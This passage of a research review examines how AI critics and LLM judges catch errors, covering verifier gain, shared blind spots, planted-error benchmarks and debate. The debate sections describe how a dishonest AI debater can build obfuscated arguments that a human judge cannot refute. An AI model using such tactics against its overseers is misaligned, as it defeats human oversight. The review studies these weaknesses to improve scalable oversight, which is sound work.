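A critic can also divide the check into separate questions and read the whole output for each one. It might first check whether the sports hall report covers every cost, then whether its figures agree. This avoids the main danger of dividing the output into sections, because the critic can still compare figures on page 1 with those on page 9.

The measured benefit is modest. Kwok and colleagues' verifier, Gemini 2.5 Flash, ranked pairs of attempts correctly 75.2% to 76.4% of the time using one of three criteria, and 78.3% of the time with all three combined. But some of that gain may come from running three evaluations instead of one. Repeating the same question raised accuracy from 74.7% with one evaluation to 77.4% with 16.

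They averaged the criterion scores, which doesn't meet the condition for safe division. Suppose one attempt scores 20, 20 and 5 out of 20 on the three criteria, and another scores 14 on each. The first has the higher average, 15 against 14, even if its 5 reflects a fatal error. Requiring attempts to pass every criterion would rule out the first, but it would also mean rejecting a good attempt over one mistaken objection.

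Separate criteria give a weak judge more decisions to get wrong. In *Time to REFLECT*, rubrics helped all four judges evaluate reports but did not always help them evaluate the agents' work. When Qwen3-32B scored that work step by step, the rubric reduced its success rate from 34.3% to 21.4%.

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested how well judges apply individual requirements. It used 2,458 cases in which people had decided whether a research report or a record of a coding agent's work met one requirement. On research reports, the best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 94.7%, where 50% is chance. On coding work, the best judge, GPT-5.4, scored 89.4%. Human annotators scored about the same, with 94.5% on reports and 90.5% on coding work.

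These requirements are easier to check than many a critic would face, because Peng and colleagues removed any that were ambiguous, called for a subjective preference or combined several conditions. Even a single clear requirement may need evidence from many places. To confirm that an agent always used a tool properly, for example, a judge has to inspect every use of it. The coding records averaged about 49,000 tokens (word fragments), compared with 7,000 for the reports.

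The judges mostly failed in two ways. In "partial satisfaction", the judge misses flaws by accepting evidence for part of a requirement as if it met the whole. For example, one coding assistant had hidden instructions not to reveal passwords and not to mention that rule. It refused to reveal a password but said a rule forbade it. When asked whether the assistant had kept its instructions hidden, the judge said yes because the assistant had protected the password. In "requirement expansion", the judge raises false alarms by adding conditions of its own, such as a particular wording, and rejecting work that meets the actual requirement.

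Three of the strongest judges made mostly different mistakes. Their errors overlapped by an average of only 16.1% on research reports and 20.6% on coding work, which suggests that a second judge of a different kind could catch many of the first one's errors. By contrast, repeated votes by the same judge added little after the first three to five.

Checking several requirements in one call saves money, but it can undo the benefit of separating them. When Peng and colleagues gave judges four or five requirements at once, every judge they tested did worse on coding work, often by more than 10 percentage points. On the shorter research reports, the effect was small and inconsistent.

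### Who draws up the parts

Checking every part helps little if the model under test chooses the parts. The model that omitted the sports hall's grid connection would probably also leave it off a list of costs to check. A critic could then confirm every item on the list and approve the report.

Yin, who grades methods of checking by where their ground truth comes from, built a system that ran into this problem. A language model divided mathematics problems into parts and solved them, ordinary software checked the results, and the model combined them into a final answer. The software passed all 42 of its own tests, but the system still failed in two ways:

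- **Contaminated decomposition:** the model set up the wrong subproblems, so the software checked correct answers to the wrong questions.
- **Unchecked combination:** the model changed the answer while combining the parts, after the software had approved them.

In one case, the model's final answer was the range from −1 to 1, but the correct answer was 0 to 1. Checking the steps couldn't reveal this error because it came after them, but a separate check of the final answer revealed it.

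The system solved 16, 15 and 13 of 20 problems in three runs, while the model on its own solved all 20 every time. Since the model made no mistakes, the experiment couldn't show any benefit from checking. It does show that dividing a problem can introduce errors, but it used only one family of models, so it provides little evidence about how common these failures are.

In principle, adding a check that the whole follows from the parts would fix both failures. If this check and all the others pass, the whole must be correct. But the extra check may be as hard as the original task.

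### When nobody can name the wrong step

Even a safe division is useless if nobody can tell which part is wrong. Researchers encountered this problem while testing debate, in which two AI models defend opposing answers and a person judges between them.

According to *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a model's reasoning may be short but take far too many steps to write out in a form people can judge. In many versions of debate, the debaters therefore divide a claim into smaller ones, choose one to dispute, and divide that again until the judge can settle it. If every claim has three parts, an argument ten levels deep ends in 59,049 small claims. A single debate follows the path to only one of them, so the honest debater needs to know which path leads to the error.

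*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes debates about physics questions between people, with human judges. In these debates, a dishonest debater could often build an "obfuscated argument". Both debaters know that its conclusion is false, so at least one step must be wrong, but neither knows which. The argument has too many steps for random checks to find the error. The honest debater can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

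Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from a code-breaking challenge. A quick test proves that it isn't prime, but no known method can find its factors in a reasonable time. A dishonest debater picks some number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false but can't tell which. Anyone who could reliably judge the first claim for every X could find the smaller factor after about 1,024 answers by repeatedly halving the range of possible values.

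Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool a judge, because the false argument looks different from an honest one. The physics arguments were harder to tell apart. A dishonest debater can build an argument like these by choosing a claim that would be true if the debater's answer were right and has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater argues that this claim supports the answer, then defends the claim with another chosen the same way. After many repetitions, the argument probably contains several false claims, and the debater doesn't need to know which ones are false.

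Honest arguments can also be long and depend on every step. Barnes and Christiano wrote out less than half of one honest argument and already had about 30 claims. The largest disagreement over any final claim was between probabilities of about 100% and 96%, so a judge would often have had to be at least 99% sure to side with the honest debater. Barnes and Christiano had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the errors in the dishonest arguments.

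They concluded that people should trust a long argument only if random checks would probably find a flaw in it. Suppose an argument has 10,000 steps and a critic checks 100 of them at random. If only one step is wrong, the critic has a 1% chance of finding it. But if the conclusion can be wrong only when at least 1,000 steps are wrong, then whenever the conclusion is wrong, the critic will almost certainly find a wrong step.

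### Estimating instead of pointing

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a debate in which the critic doesn't have to find the wrong step. One model, the prover, divides its argument into claims, and the other, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. The prover then picks a claim, says whether its probability is too high or too low, and divides that claim further. This repeats until a person judges a small claim directly. In each round, the prover gains if it was right about the direction of the estimator's error and loses if it was wrong, in proportion to the size of the error.

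Suppose the prover's argument depends on ten claims, exactly one of which is false. The estimator can detect that one is false, but neither model can identify which. The estimator can then give each claim a 90% chance of being true and the whole argument no chance. If the prover picks a claim at random and challenges the 90% as too low, it gains 10 points nine times out of ten and loses 90 points otherwise, so its average gain is zero.

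A dishonest estimator could use the same probabilities against an argument whose ten claims are all true. Each estimate would be off by only 10 percentage points, but the estimate for the conclusion would be off by 100. To rule this out, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require the argument to be stable. A division is ρ-stable if the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong whenever each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong.

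For ten claims that must all be true, ρ is 10. Now suppose 40 of 60 studies find that a drug works, and the conclusion is that most of the studies find this. At least ten of the 40 would have to be wrong for the conclusion to be false. If each is wrong with probability ε, then 40ε are wrong on average, so the probability that ten or more are wrong is at most 4ε. So ρ is 4, and it would still be 4 with 6,000 studies in the same proportions.

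Under these rules, an honest prover with a stable argument can win against any estimator. An honest estimator can match a dishonest prover on average without using much more computation than the prover, even if the argument is unstable. The method is therefore cautious and rejects some true arguments because it can't distinguish them from false ones.

These guarantees also require the honest prover to know the answer to every claim it raises, the person to judge the final claim correctly, and training to reach a state in which each model responds almost as well as possible to the other. Even then, the guarantees hold only on average over many questions, so the judge may still pick the wrong side in a particular debate.

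The method saves work only when ρ is much smaller than the number of parts. With three levels of debate, it takes on the order of 4^3 = 64 debates to get a useful training signal if ρ is 4, compared with 10^3 = 1,000 if the debaters divide each claim into ten parts and pick one at random. But the proven limit on the estimator's computation includes a factor of 2^(3q) for q parts, which is about a billion for ten parts. The number of parts at each level therefore has to stay small, which limits how much work the method can save.

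Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove theorems but don't test the method on models. An earlier version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which made the main theorem wrong, and a July 2026 revision fixes the error. They think the method is better suited to conclusions drawn from many pieces of uncertain evidence than to mathematical proofs, where one wrong step can invalidate the whole argument. They suggest that debaters could give mathematical claims to a proof checker and use debate for the rest.

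### Writing a proof so that errors show everywhere

An error in one place among thousands is hard to find by checking places at random. The PCP theorem (short for "probabilistically checkable proof"), which computer scientists proved in 1992, shows how rewriting a proof can solve this problem. It covers any claim with a proof that a computer can check quickly. The prover can rewrite the proof in a longer but still manageable form, which a checker can test by reading a small number of randomly chosen bits, the same number however long the proof is. If the claim is true and the prover has rewritten its proof correctly, the test always passes. If the claim is false, anything offered as a proof fails at least half the time, so repeating the test soon makes a false pass very unlikely.

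The rewriting works by spreading information out. Suppose two lists of 1,000 numbers differ in one place. Comparing them at one random place has a 0.1% chance of finding the difference. Now suppose each list is used as the coefficients of a polynomial, an expression of the form a + bx + cx² and so on, and is replaced by the polynomial's values at 100,000 different points. Two different polynomials of this kind can agree at no more than 999 points, so comparing the values at one random point finds a difference at least 99% of the time. Freivalds's check of a matrix product also uses random combinations to detect a single wrong number. The PCP theorem needs much more, because the checker has no correct version to compare with. The checker also has to test that the text consists of a polynomial's values and that they represent a valid proof.

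How local an error is therefore depends partly on how the work is written. The rewritten proof of a false claim has faults almost everywhere, so its error is about as dispersed as possible, measured by the number of sites. The error is still easy to catch because each test needs only a few bits.

The theorem doesn't carry over directly to prose because it requires exact rules for what counts as a valid step, and no such rules exist for a claim like "this is a reasonable price for a roof". It also requires a complete proof to rewrite, whereas an expert may be right for reasons that nobody has written down in full. The rewritten proof would be unreadable, so the critic would have to run the test as a program. A failed test would show only that something was wrong, not which step of the original argument to fix.

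A writer can still borrow the idea of making errors show in more than one place. In double-entry bookkeeping, an accountant records every payment twice, once as a debit and once as a credit, so a slip in one entry makes the two totals differ. Similarly, the sports hall report could list the roof area and other assumptions in one table and refer to it in every calculation, so a critic could check each calculation against the table without searching the other pages. But the bookkeeping totals still match if a payment is missing or if both entries contain the same wrong amount.

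## Does checking require the same knowledge as producing?

A critic that relies on the same knowledge as the writer can miss an error because it may share the mistake that caused it.

Some checks need much less knowledge than the work itself. For example, a critic that knows only the rules of Sudoku can check a completed grid. But suppose someone asks a model where a little-known politician was born, and it answers "Dundee". Nothing in the answer shows whether it is right. The critic has to know the birthplace or look it up, and a critic that knows it could have answered the question itself. Any error is confined to a single word, but that doesn't help the critic detect it.

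A model can learn to check work that it can't produce. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trained a small model to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Given a real cycle and a false one in a network it hadn't seen before, the model ranked the real one higher 99.3% of the time. It never produced a correct cycle, even for the networks it had trained on. But it was trained on labelled pairs, and a critic of business reports has no comparable training data for most of the errors it might meet.

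### Verifier gain

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, compared tasks of both kinds. They used 37 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families, ranging from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The models solved problems from nine benchmarks and judged whether their own and other models' answers were correct.

The main measure was verifier gain, the accuracy of the answers a verifier accepts minus the solver's accuracy on its own. Suppose a solver gets 60 of 100 answers right, and a verifier accepts 54 of the right answers and 12 of the 40 wrong ones. Then 54 of the 66 accepted answers are right, or 81.8%, so the verifier gain is 21.8 percentage points. A verifier that accepts everything has a gain of zero, however good the solver is.

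Verifier gain predicts how much answers improve if a solver keeps trying until the verifier accepts one. Lu and colleagues tested this with 144 solver-verifier pairs, and the actual improvement matched the prediction more closely when they allowed ten attempts than three.

The nine benchmarks fell into two groups:

- **Higher gain:** school mathematics (GSM8K), competition mathematics (AIME), Sudoku and 3SAT.
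- **Lower gain:** common-sense questions (CSQA), graduate-level science questions (GPQA), exam questions in science and in social science (two parts of MMLU), and matrix multiplication.

Lu and colleagues say the gains on factual questions are low because checking an answer takes essentially the same knowledge as finding it. Sudoku and 3SAT are different because the time needed to solve them can grow exponentially with the size of the problem, while checking a solution stays quick.

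### Other explanations for the two groups

Matrix multiplication doesn't fit this explanation well, because it requires no factual knowledge. Lu and colleagues point out that checking a product has no shortcut like the one for Sudoku. Freivalds's method is a shortcut, but it would save little on the four-by-four matrices they used. Their explanation could be broadened to say that gains are low wherever the verifier has to repeat the solver's work, whether recall or arithmetic. But gains were high on school mathematics problems, where checking an answer often also means working it out again.

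The puzzles were also too small for exponential growth to matter much. Each Sudoku grid had only 12 of its 81 numbers missing, and each 3SAT formula had at most eight variables and eight clauses. Choosing true or false at random for each variable would satisfy even a typical eight-clause formula about a third of the time.

The answer format may explain part of the difference. The factual benchmarks are multiple-choice, while the mathematics problems require a numerical answer. Suppose a solver and a verifier each answer 60% of questions correctly, independently, and the verifier accepts an answer only if it matches its own. If two wrong numbers never match, every accepted answer is right and the verifier gain is 40 points. With four options, both models pick the same wrong one on about 5% of questions. Only 87% of accepted answers are then right, and the gain falls to 27 points even though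 both models are as accurate as before. Format can't be the whole explanation either, because matrix multiplication isn't multiple-choice.

Verifier gain also depends on how much room the solver leaves for improvement. The verifier in the example above, which accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, would add about 27 points for a solver that is right 40% of the time, but only about 3 points for one that is right 95% of the time. Lu and colleagues plotted gains against the solvers' accuracy but did not adjust for this effect. Nine benchmarks are too few to separate all these influences from each other or from problem difficulty. The grouping is therefore consistent with the idea that factual knowledge limits checking, but doesn't establish it.

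### Factual recall and Sudoku

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, had earlier found that checking answers to factual questions brought almost no benefit. They had each model write 128 answers to every question and rate them, then measured how much accuracy improved when they discarded the answers with low ratings. They also calculated a relative gap, which divides the improvement by the largest improvement possible. A rise in accuracy from 60% to 70%, for example, gives a relative gap of 25%, because accuracy could have risen by at most 40 points.

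On Natural Questions, a set of trivia questions, the largest model in Alibaba's Qwen-2 family answered 41.5% correctly, which left many errors to remove. Discarding its low-rated answers raised its accuracy by only 0.3 points, and no model in the family gained as much as one point.

Those results come from a check in which the model labelled each answer "correct" or "incorrect" without reasoning first. Song and colleagues found this method unreliable for some models on mathematics. The results don't rule out that a model would do better if it reasoned at length or searched for sources.

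Sudoku gave the opposite result, but only for large models. On four-by-four puzzles, checking raised the accuracy of the largest Qwen-2 model from 8.8% to 25.8%, while the three smaller ones gained almost nothing. All four models had the rules, but a critic also has to apply them correctly. Song and colleagues suggest that the models had seen plenty of checked mathematics during training but very little checked Sudoku.

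### When recognising a fact is easier than recalling it

A critic can sometimes reject a wrong answer with less knowledge than a writer needs to produce the right one. Someone who remembers only that a politician came from a Scottish town can't name the town but can reject "Cardiff". They would still accept "Dundee" if the right answer were Perth. Whether partial knowledge is enough depends on how close the wrong answer is to the truth.

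In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) studied how this advantage arises. They invented 150 facts, such as which imaginary drug cures which imaginary disease, and trained eight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on ten sentences about each fact. Throughout training, they tested whether the models could state each fact, accept it when asked if it was true, and reject a false version.

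The models learned to check invented facts before they could state them, and the gap usually closed with more training. When the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts, the ability to state the invented ones collapsed, while the ability to check them declined more slowly. A model can therefore be better, for a time, at checking a fact than at stating it.

They also tested commercial models on real facts from 2002 to 2024: closing values of the S&P 500 share index, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers. For each fact, they asked the model to state it, to judge the true version and to judge a version with altered numbers. The first two columns of figures below are averages over the three subjects. A model that guesses would get about half of the checks right, so the last column roughly corrects for this by showing the share of facts a model would have to know to reach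 its checking score if it guessed on the rest.

| Model | Stated correctly | Checked correctly | Known, if the rest were guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 83% | 66% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 82% | 64% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36% | 67% | 34% |
| GPT 5.4 | 45% | 73% | 46% |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 30% | 63% | 26% |

The uncorrected gap is 18 to 33 points. It nearly disappears after the correction, so most of the average gap could come from yes-or-no questions being easier to guess.

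The differences are larger than the averages suggest on facts that a model has only partly learned. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 stated 50% of the scores correctly, accepted 80% of the true ones and rejected 88% of the altered ones. The same correction puts its checking at 68%, well above the 50% it could state. The altered scores were off by up to ten points, so a rough memory of the game may often have been enough to reject them.

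More reasoning didn't supply missing facts. GPT 5.4 still stated 45% correctly at a higher reasoning setting. It accepted 90% of the true versions, up from 82%, but also slightly more of the altered ones.

Davidson and colleagues suggest that Song and colleagues found no gap on Natural Questions because the models had seen those facts often enough for the gap to close. But even the largest models answered most of the questions incorrectly, which makes this explanation doubtful. It may matter more that Davidson and colleagues made up the wrong answers, while Song and colleagues had each model check its own. A model already finds its own wrong answers plausible, so they are harder for it to reject than random alterations.

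Outdated facts are hard to reject for a similar reason. When Davidson and colleagues retrained their models on a new version of an invented fact, the models stated the new version but accepted both. The commercial models showed a weaker form of this. They were more likely to accept the wrong song for a position in a weekly music chart if it had held that position a week earlier or later. The false tax rate in the sports hall report could cause the same trouble, because 15% was the standard rate of value-added tax in Britain for most of the 1980s and again in 2009. A critic that has read documents from those years may accept it.

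### Must a judge be able to answer the question?

In *No Free Labels* (2025), Krumdick and colleagues tested whether LLM judges can grade answers to questions they can't answer themselves. They collected 1,200 human-labelled model responses, including some to new finance questions. According to OwnYourAI's summary of the paper, *Unpacking the Biases and Challenges of LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, judges performed poorly on questions they couldn't answer. They agreed with the human labels much more often when they were given a good reference answer written by a person.

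The poor performance alone could mean that some questions are hard both to answer and to grade. The effect of the reference answers is better evidence that the judges lacked knowledge, because the questions and responses stayed the same. It also agrees with the experiment by Chandak and colleagues, where a very small model with the correct answer graded mathematics far better than a large model without it.

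A judge doesn't have to be able to answer a question to check an answer to it, as the model trained on Hamiltonian cycles shows. It does need some way to tell right answers from wrong ones, and for a question of fact that usually means knowing at least part of the answer or having a source to consult. So a critic that can search the web may do well on the politician's birthplace but badly on a figure that appears only in a company's private accounts.

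When developers don't have reference answers for every item, they sometimes collect a few and use them to estimate and correct a judge's bias on the rest. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (2025) proves that if the judge is no better than the model it evaluates, any such correction still requires at least half as many reference answers as evaluating without a judge.

### Shared blind spots

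A critic that holds the same false belief as the writer will confidently approve the error, whereas one that just lacks the knowledge may be unsure. Suppose a writer gets 20 facts wrong in a long report, and the critic believes 12 of the same falsehoods. Even if the critic catches every other error, its detection rate is 40%. It won't catch the remaining 12 by checking again or by checking one sentence at a time.

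Lu and colleagues found signs of this when they compared solvers and verifiers. Verifier gains were smallest when models judged their own answers and largest when they judged answers from another model family. Better solvers were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family, but slightly less likely to accept them from other families.

They then measured how similar two models' written solutions were, using a program that turns each text into a list of numbers. The more similar the solutions, the more often the verifier accepted wrong answers. Among pairs from different families, verifier gain was also lower when the solutions were more similar. Shared blind spots could explain these results, but the measure can reflect wording and style as well as reasoning. Models with similar solutions may also be similarly strong, and a strong solver's remaining errors may be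 harder for any verifier to catch.

Another possible reason models gain little from checking their own solutions is that they have already checked them while writing. Lu and colleagues searched the solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and "wait", and found them in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1% to 2% of those by the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. If the first check has already removed the errors that the model can recognise, a second adds little because the remaining errors are mostly ones it cannot recognise.

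Using several critics helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of any two of their ten judges, where 0 would mean no relationship and 1 would mean identical errors. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

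Ten judges that agree provide about as much evidence as three or four independent ones. In up to 28% of comparisons between two systems, one appeared significantly better only because the analysis ignored errors the judges shared.

Choosing critics from different developers should reduce the overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are more strongly correlated between models with the same developer or architecture. But errors are also more strongly correlated between more accurate models, so the overlap may grow as models improve.

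Even models from different companies can miss the same errors. In the basketball test, GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash both accepted an altered score 17.2% of the time, more than twice the 7.5% expected if their errors were independent. For share prices the rate was 3.0%, more than three times the expected rate.

Not all shared errors come from shared false beliefs. Two models that guess on the same obscure games will often be wrong together without believing the same thing. The human labels may also be wrong. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that two different kinds of AI judge made many of the same errors, but its data could not separate the possible causes it lists, which include shared training, criteria that people apply without writing them down, and disagreement among the human raters. To test whether critics share a blind spot, a developer therefore needs cases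 where the correct answer is clear and the critics still agree on a wrong one.

### Can the writer supply the missing knowledge?

Explaining an answer can make it easier to check. A one-word answer such as "Dundee" is hard to check, but if the writer's explanation mentions a parish register, the critic can look it up. But an explanation may also make a wrong answer more convincing.

*Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) measured which of these happens. Three small commercial models judged whether answers to mathematics and factual questions were correct, first from the answer alone and then with the writer's explanation. The researchers sorted the answers into four groups by whether the answer was correct and whether the judge had judged it correctly without the explanation. They then averaged the judges' accuracy with explanations over the four groups, so a judge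 that accepts every answer scores 50%.

More accurate writers generally scored lower on this measure. The table gives the results for wrong answers by four writers on MMLU exam questions. It shows how often the judges rejected these answers with the explanation in front of them:

| Writer | Writer's accuracy | Errors missed without the explanation | Errors caught without the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
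| OLMo2-7B | 56.3% | 47.9% | 84.4% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 62.4% | 32.9% | 65.7% |
| Llama4-Maverick | 77.1% | 16.6% | 35.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 83.3% | 5.2% | 27.5% |

With DeepSeek's explanations, the judges rejected only about a quarter of the wrong answers they had correctly rejected before. Some of that drop may come from the test itself, because the judges could reason before judging a bare answer but had to judge an explained one immediately. But this applies to all four writers, so it can't by itself explain the differences between them.

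The results show that a critic can't rely on a more capable model's explanations to expose its mistakes. They don't prove that better writers explain their errors more persuasively, because a more accurate writer also makes its errors on different and probably harder questions. The trend also had exceptions. On competition mathematics, Llama4-Maverick got 90% of the answers right and had the highest score of the seven writers on this measure.

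Explanations didn't help people much. In a small study, 19 students judged answers to mathematics problems correctly 83.6% of the time without explanations and 80.9% with them.

Zhu and colleagues then tried rewriting the explanations without changing the answers. Clearer steps, simpler wording and a more formal style did not consistently help. Making only the least confident answers sound uncertain worked no better than doing so for all of them, because the models' confidence poorly predicted which answers were wrong.

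Comparing each mathematics solution with other attempts at the same problem and pointing out where they disagreed raised the score by 2 to 8 percentage points for all three writers tested. The same method brought no consistent gain on factual questions. A critic can work through two calculations that disagree, but to settle a disagreement about a fact it needs to know which version is true.

Outside information did help on factual questions. A stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, checked each claim in an explanation, and the rewritten text noted which claims were wrong or unverifiable. The judges' scores rose by 3 to 9 points. The notes stated that particular claims were false, so the judges may have just believed them. The improvement therefore came from the stronger model's knowledge, and it would not extend to claims that both the stronger model and the writer got wrong.

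## How much of the pattern comes from difficulty, the models involved or planted errors?

Local and dispersed errors usually differ in more than location. Dispersed errors may come from harder problems or stronger writers. Experimenters who plant errors mostly plant local ones, and these may be easier to catch for reasons other than being local. Any of these differences could make dispersed errors look harder to catch even if locality had no effect.

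### Difficulty, writers and verifiers

*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) examines how verdicts depend on the problem's difficulty, the strength of the model that wrote the answer and the strength of the verifier. The study used GPT-4o and 14 open-weight models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, each as both writer and verifier. The models wrote 64 solutions to each of 4,444 problems, of which 2,347 were in mathematics, 1,196 tested college-level knowledge and 901 tested reasoning in ordinary language. Each verifier judged eight solutions per writer and problem without seeing the reference answer. Where possible, half of the eight were correct. Zhou and colleagues measured a problem's difficulty by how often the 15 models solved it.

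As the problems got harder, verifiers raised more false alarms by rejecting correct solutions, but their detection rate for wrong solutions showed no consistent trend. Zhou and colleagues noticed that verifiers tend to solve the problem themselves and compare answers, which can lead them to reject a correct solution when their own answer is wrong. On hard problems, 39.1% of GPT-4o's false alarms contained a mistake in its own solution, according to another model that checked its reasoning.

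A verifier that accepts only answers matching its own can keep a high detection rate on problems it can't solve, provided two wrong answers rarely match. If it solves 95% of easy problems and 20% of hard ones, its false alarm rate rises from 5% to 80%, but it still rejects nearly every wrong answer. Difficulty therefore explains missed errors less well than one might expect, at least for problems with a single right answer. It can still explain differences in overall accuracy, which also depends on false alarms.

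The writer's strength had a much larger effect on detection. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions by Llama 3.1 8B, but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. Zhou and colleagues used only problems that every writer had got wrong at least once, so the strong writers' errors didn't come from a harder set of problems. Verifiers are more likely to accept solutions from models that resemble them, which may exaggerate this gap because Qwen2.5-72B was judging another Qwen model. But nearly all the other verifiers also caught a smaller share of the stronger writers' errors.

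Wrong reference answers may explain part of the fall. Suppose 2% of the references are wrong. If the writer solves half of the problems, about 2% of the answers marked wrong are actually right, and this share rises to about 28% if the writer solves 95% of the problems. A verifier that correctly accepts those answers appears to miss errors, but this would lower a detection rate of 68% only to about 49%.

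A verifier's own ability to solve problems mattered most at medium difficulty. Zhou and colleagues scored verifiers by averaging their accuracy on correct and wrong solutions, so guessing earns about 50%:

| Share of attempts that solved the problem | Effect of a stronger verifier |
|---|---|
| 10% to 30% | Little improvement, with accuracy in mathematics levelling off at about 65% |
| 40% to 50% | Steady improvement, with a correlation above 0.9 |
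| 80% to 90% | Steady improvement at first, then large gains once the verifier solves about 90% of such problems |

A stronger verifier is not always worth its cost. GPT-4o improved results little more than the far smaller Qwen2.5-7B when problems were very easy or very hard, or when the model writing the solutions was strong. In those cases, either verifier raised results by at most about 10 percentage points. GPT-4o helped weaker writers more than stronger ones. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, its verdicts reduced Gemma 2 27B's lead over Gemma 2 9B from 10.3 points to 2.5.

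These models date from 2024 and 2025. Zhou and colleagues found that models trained to reason at length also had more trouble detecting stronger writers' errors than weaker writers' errors. A strong critic can still catch many of a strong writer's errors, as Fable 5 did in the physics study.

### How a strong writer can imitate a locality effect

Zhou and colleagues suggest that strong writers' errors are harder to detect because the rest of the solution is consistent with them. A strong writer might overlook a case early on and then reason correctly from there, while a weak one contradicts itself or makes arithmetic mistakes. They had GPT-4.1 mini check wrong solutions for "surface-level" errors (self-contradictions, basic mathematical mistakes and missing final answers). These became less common as the writers got stronger.

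The errors that remain are hard to catch because fewer are arithmetic slips and more are omissions, the surrounding reasoning is more convincing, and the verifier is more likely to share the belief behind them. When a study pools errors by different writers, an effect that seems to come from locality may therefore come from something else.

Suppose a critic catches 70% of a weak writer's errors and 20% of a strong writer's, whether they are local or dispersed. Each writer makes 100 errors, of which 80 are local for the weak writer and 30 for the strong one:

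| Writer | Local errors caught | Dispersed errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56 of 80 (70%) | 14 of 20 (70%) |
| Strong | 6 of 30 (20%) | 14 of 70 (20%) |
| Both together | 62 of 110 (56%) | 28 of 90 (31%) |

The pooled figures show a gap of 25 percentage points between local and dispersed errors, but there is no gap within either writer's errors.

Conversely, the writer's strength could matter partly because strong writers make fewer local errors. The decline in surface-level errors fits this explanation but doesn't establish it, because surface-level errors aren't always local. A self-contradiction, for example, may involve two distant passages. Zhou and colleagues didn't sort errors by how much text a verifier had to compare, so their results can't separate the two explanations.

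### What planted errors leave out

Experimenters who plant an error know what is wrong and where, so they can easily tell whether a critic found it. They can also keep the original as a sound version for measuring false alarms. This works best for single edits, like those in *Time to REFLECT*. It is much harder to plant a shared assumption that undermines ten papers, or a slight bias in 100 cost estimates, and be sure that nothing else has changed. Benchmarks with planted errors therefore tend to overrepresent local errors.

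A planted error may also be easier to catch than the same error made naturally. Suppose an experimenter changes the correct total on page 4 of the sports hall report from £195,000 to £205,000. If the summary on page 1 still gives £195,000, a critic can notice the conflict without adding up the figures. A writer who made this mistake would probably have copied the wrong total into the summary.

Planting can also make errors harder to catch. For example, CriticGPT's planted bugs had to be ones that an existing critic sometimes missed.

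Using natural errors doesn't solve the problem, because researchers can collect only the ones somebody has found. Suppose a set of reports contains 100 local and 100 dispersed errors, and reviewers find 90 of the local ones and 20 of the dispersed ones. Dispersed errors make up half of the errors in the reports but only 18% of those collected. A critic tested on that collection could score well while missing most dispersed errors.

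### Flaws planted in clinical trials

In an October 2026 preprint, a team led by Ruslan Rust of the University of Southern California tested how well recent critics find planted flaws. According to the Polish technology site GeekWeek, the team gave 15 models the material from a 2008 study in which 607 human reviewers had assessed three papers on clinical trials. The experimenters had planted methodological errors in those papers, such as a faulty procedure for assigning patients to groups.

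The human reviewers found 27% of the planted errors on average. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 found 96%, and the weakest model found more than half. The models might have seen the old papers during training, so Rust's team also tested them on 58 trials published in 2026, most after the models' training had ended. The models had no internet access, and the best result was 99%.

Гоменюк (2026), in *Большие языковые модели лучше людей обнаружили методологические ошибки в клинических исследованиях*, adds that the newer papers contained the same 14 types of error as the old ones. Fable 5 and Opus 5 graded the reviews against a fixed answer key, without knowing who had written them. Both graders and the best critic come from Anthropic, but the graders had little opportunity to favour that critic because the answer key was fixed.

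The comparison with people is less fair. Nobody had asked the 2008 reviewers to list every flaw, so many may have stopped once they found one serious enough to reject the paper. The computer scientist Nihar Shah made this objection in *Science*, noting that a model doesn't stop after finding such a flaw. Some of today's guidelines for clinical trials were also not yet widely used in 2008. The 27% is therefore a poor estimate of what reviewers could find if they looked for every flaw.

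GeekWeek reports that the models found flaws in 14% to 29% of cases on papers without planted errors. If a case means one type of error in one paper, a model that looks for all 14 types would raise about two to four objections per paper. Some of these objections may be correct, because a paper without planted errors can still have natural ones. The models criticised articles from leading medical journals, most often because the articles' conclusions went further than the results supported.

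That objection can concern a dispersed error, the kind that planted edits tend to leave out. To find it, a critic may have to compare the conclusion with the methods, the results and the limitations of the data. But the unaltered papers have no answer key, so nobody can calculate how often the models were right about them.

We also can't tell much from the high scores about how many dispersed errors the models missed. Suppose half of the errors in real trial papers resemble the planted ones, and a critic finds 96% of those. Its detection rate for all errors could range from 48%, if it finds none of the others, to 98%, if it finds them all.

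Clinical trials may be unusually easy to check because they follow strict rules, as GeekWeek notes. A critic that knows those rules can check for details such as how the researchers assigned patients or whether an ethics committee approved the trial, so some omissions are much easier to notice than a missing cost in a report on a sports hall.

### Objections to real papers
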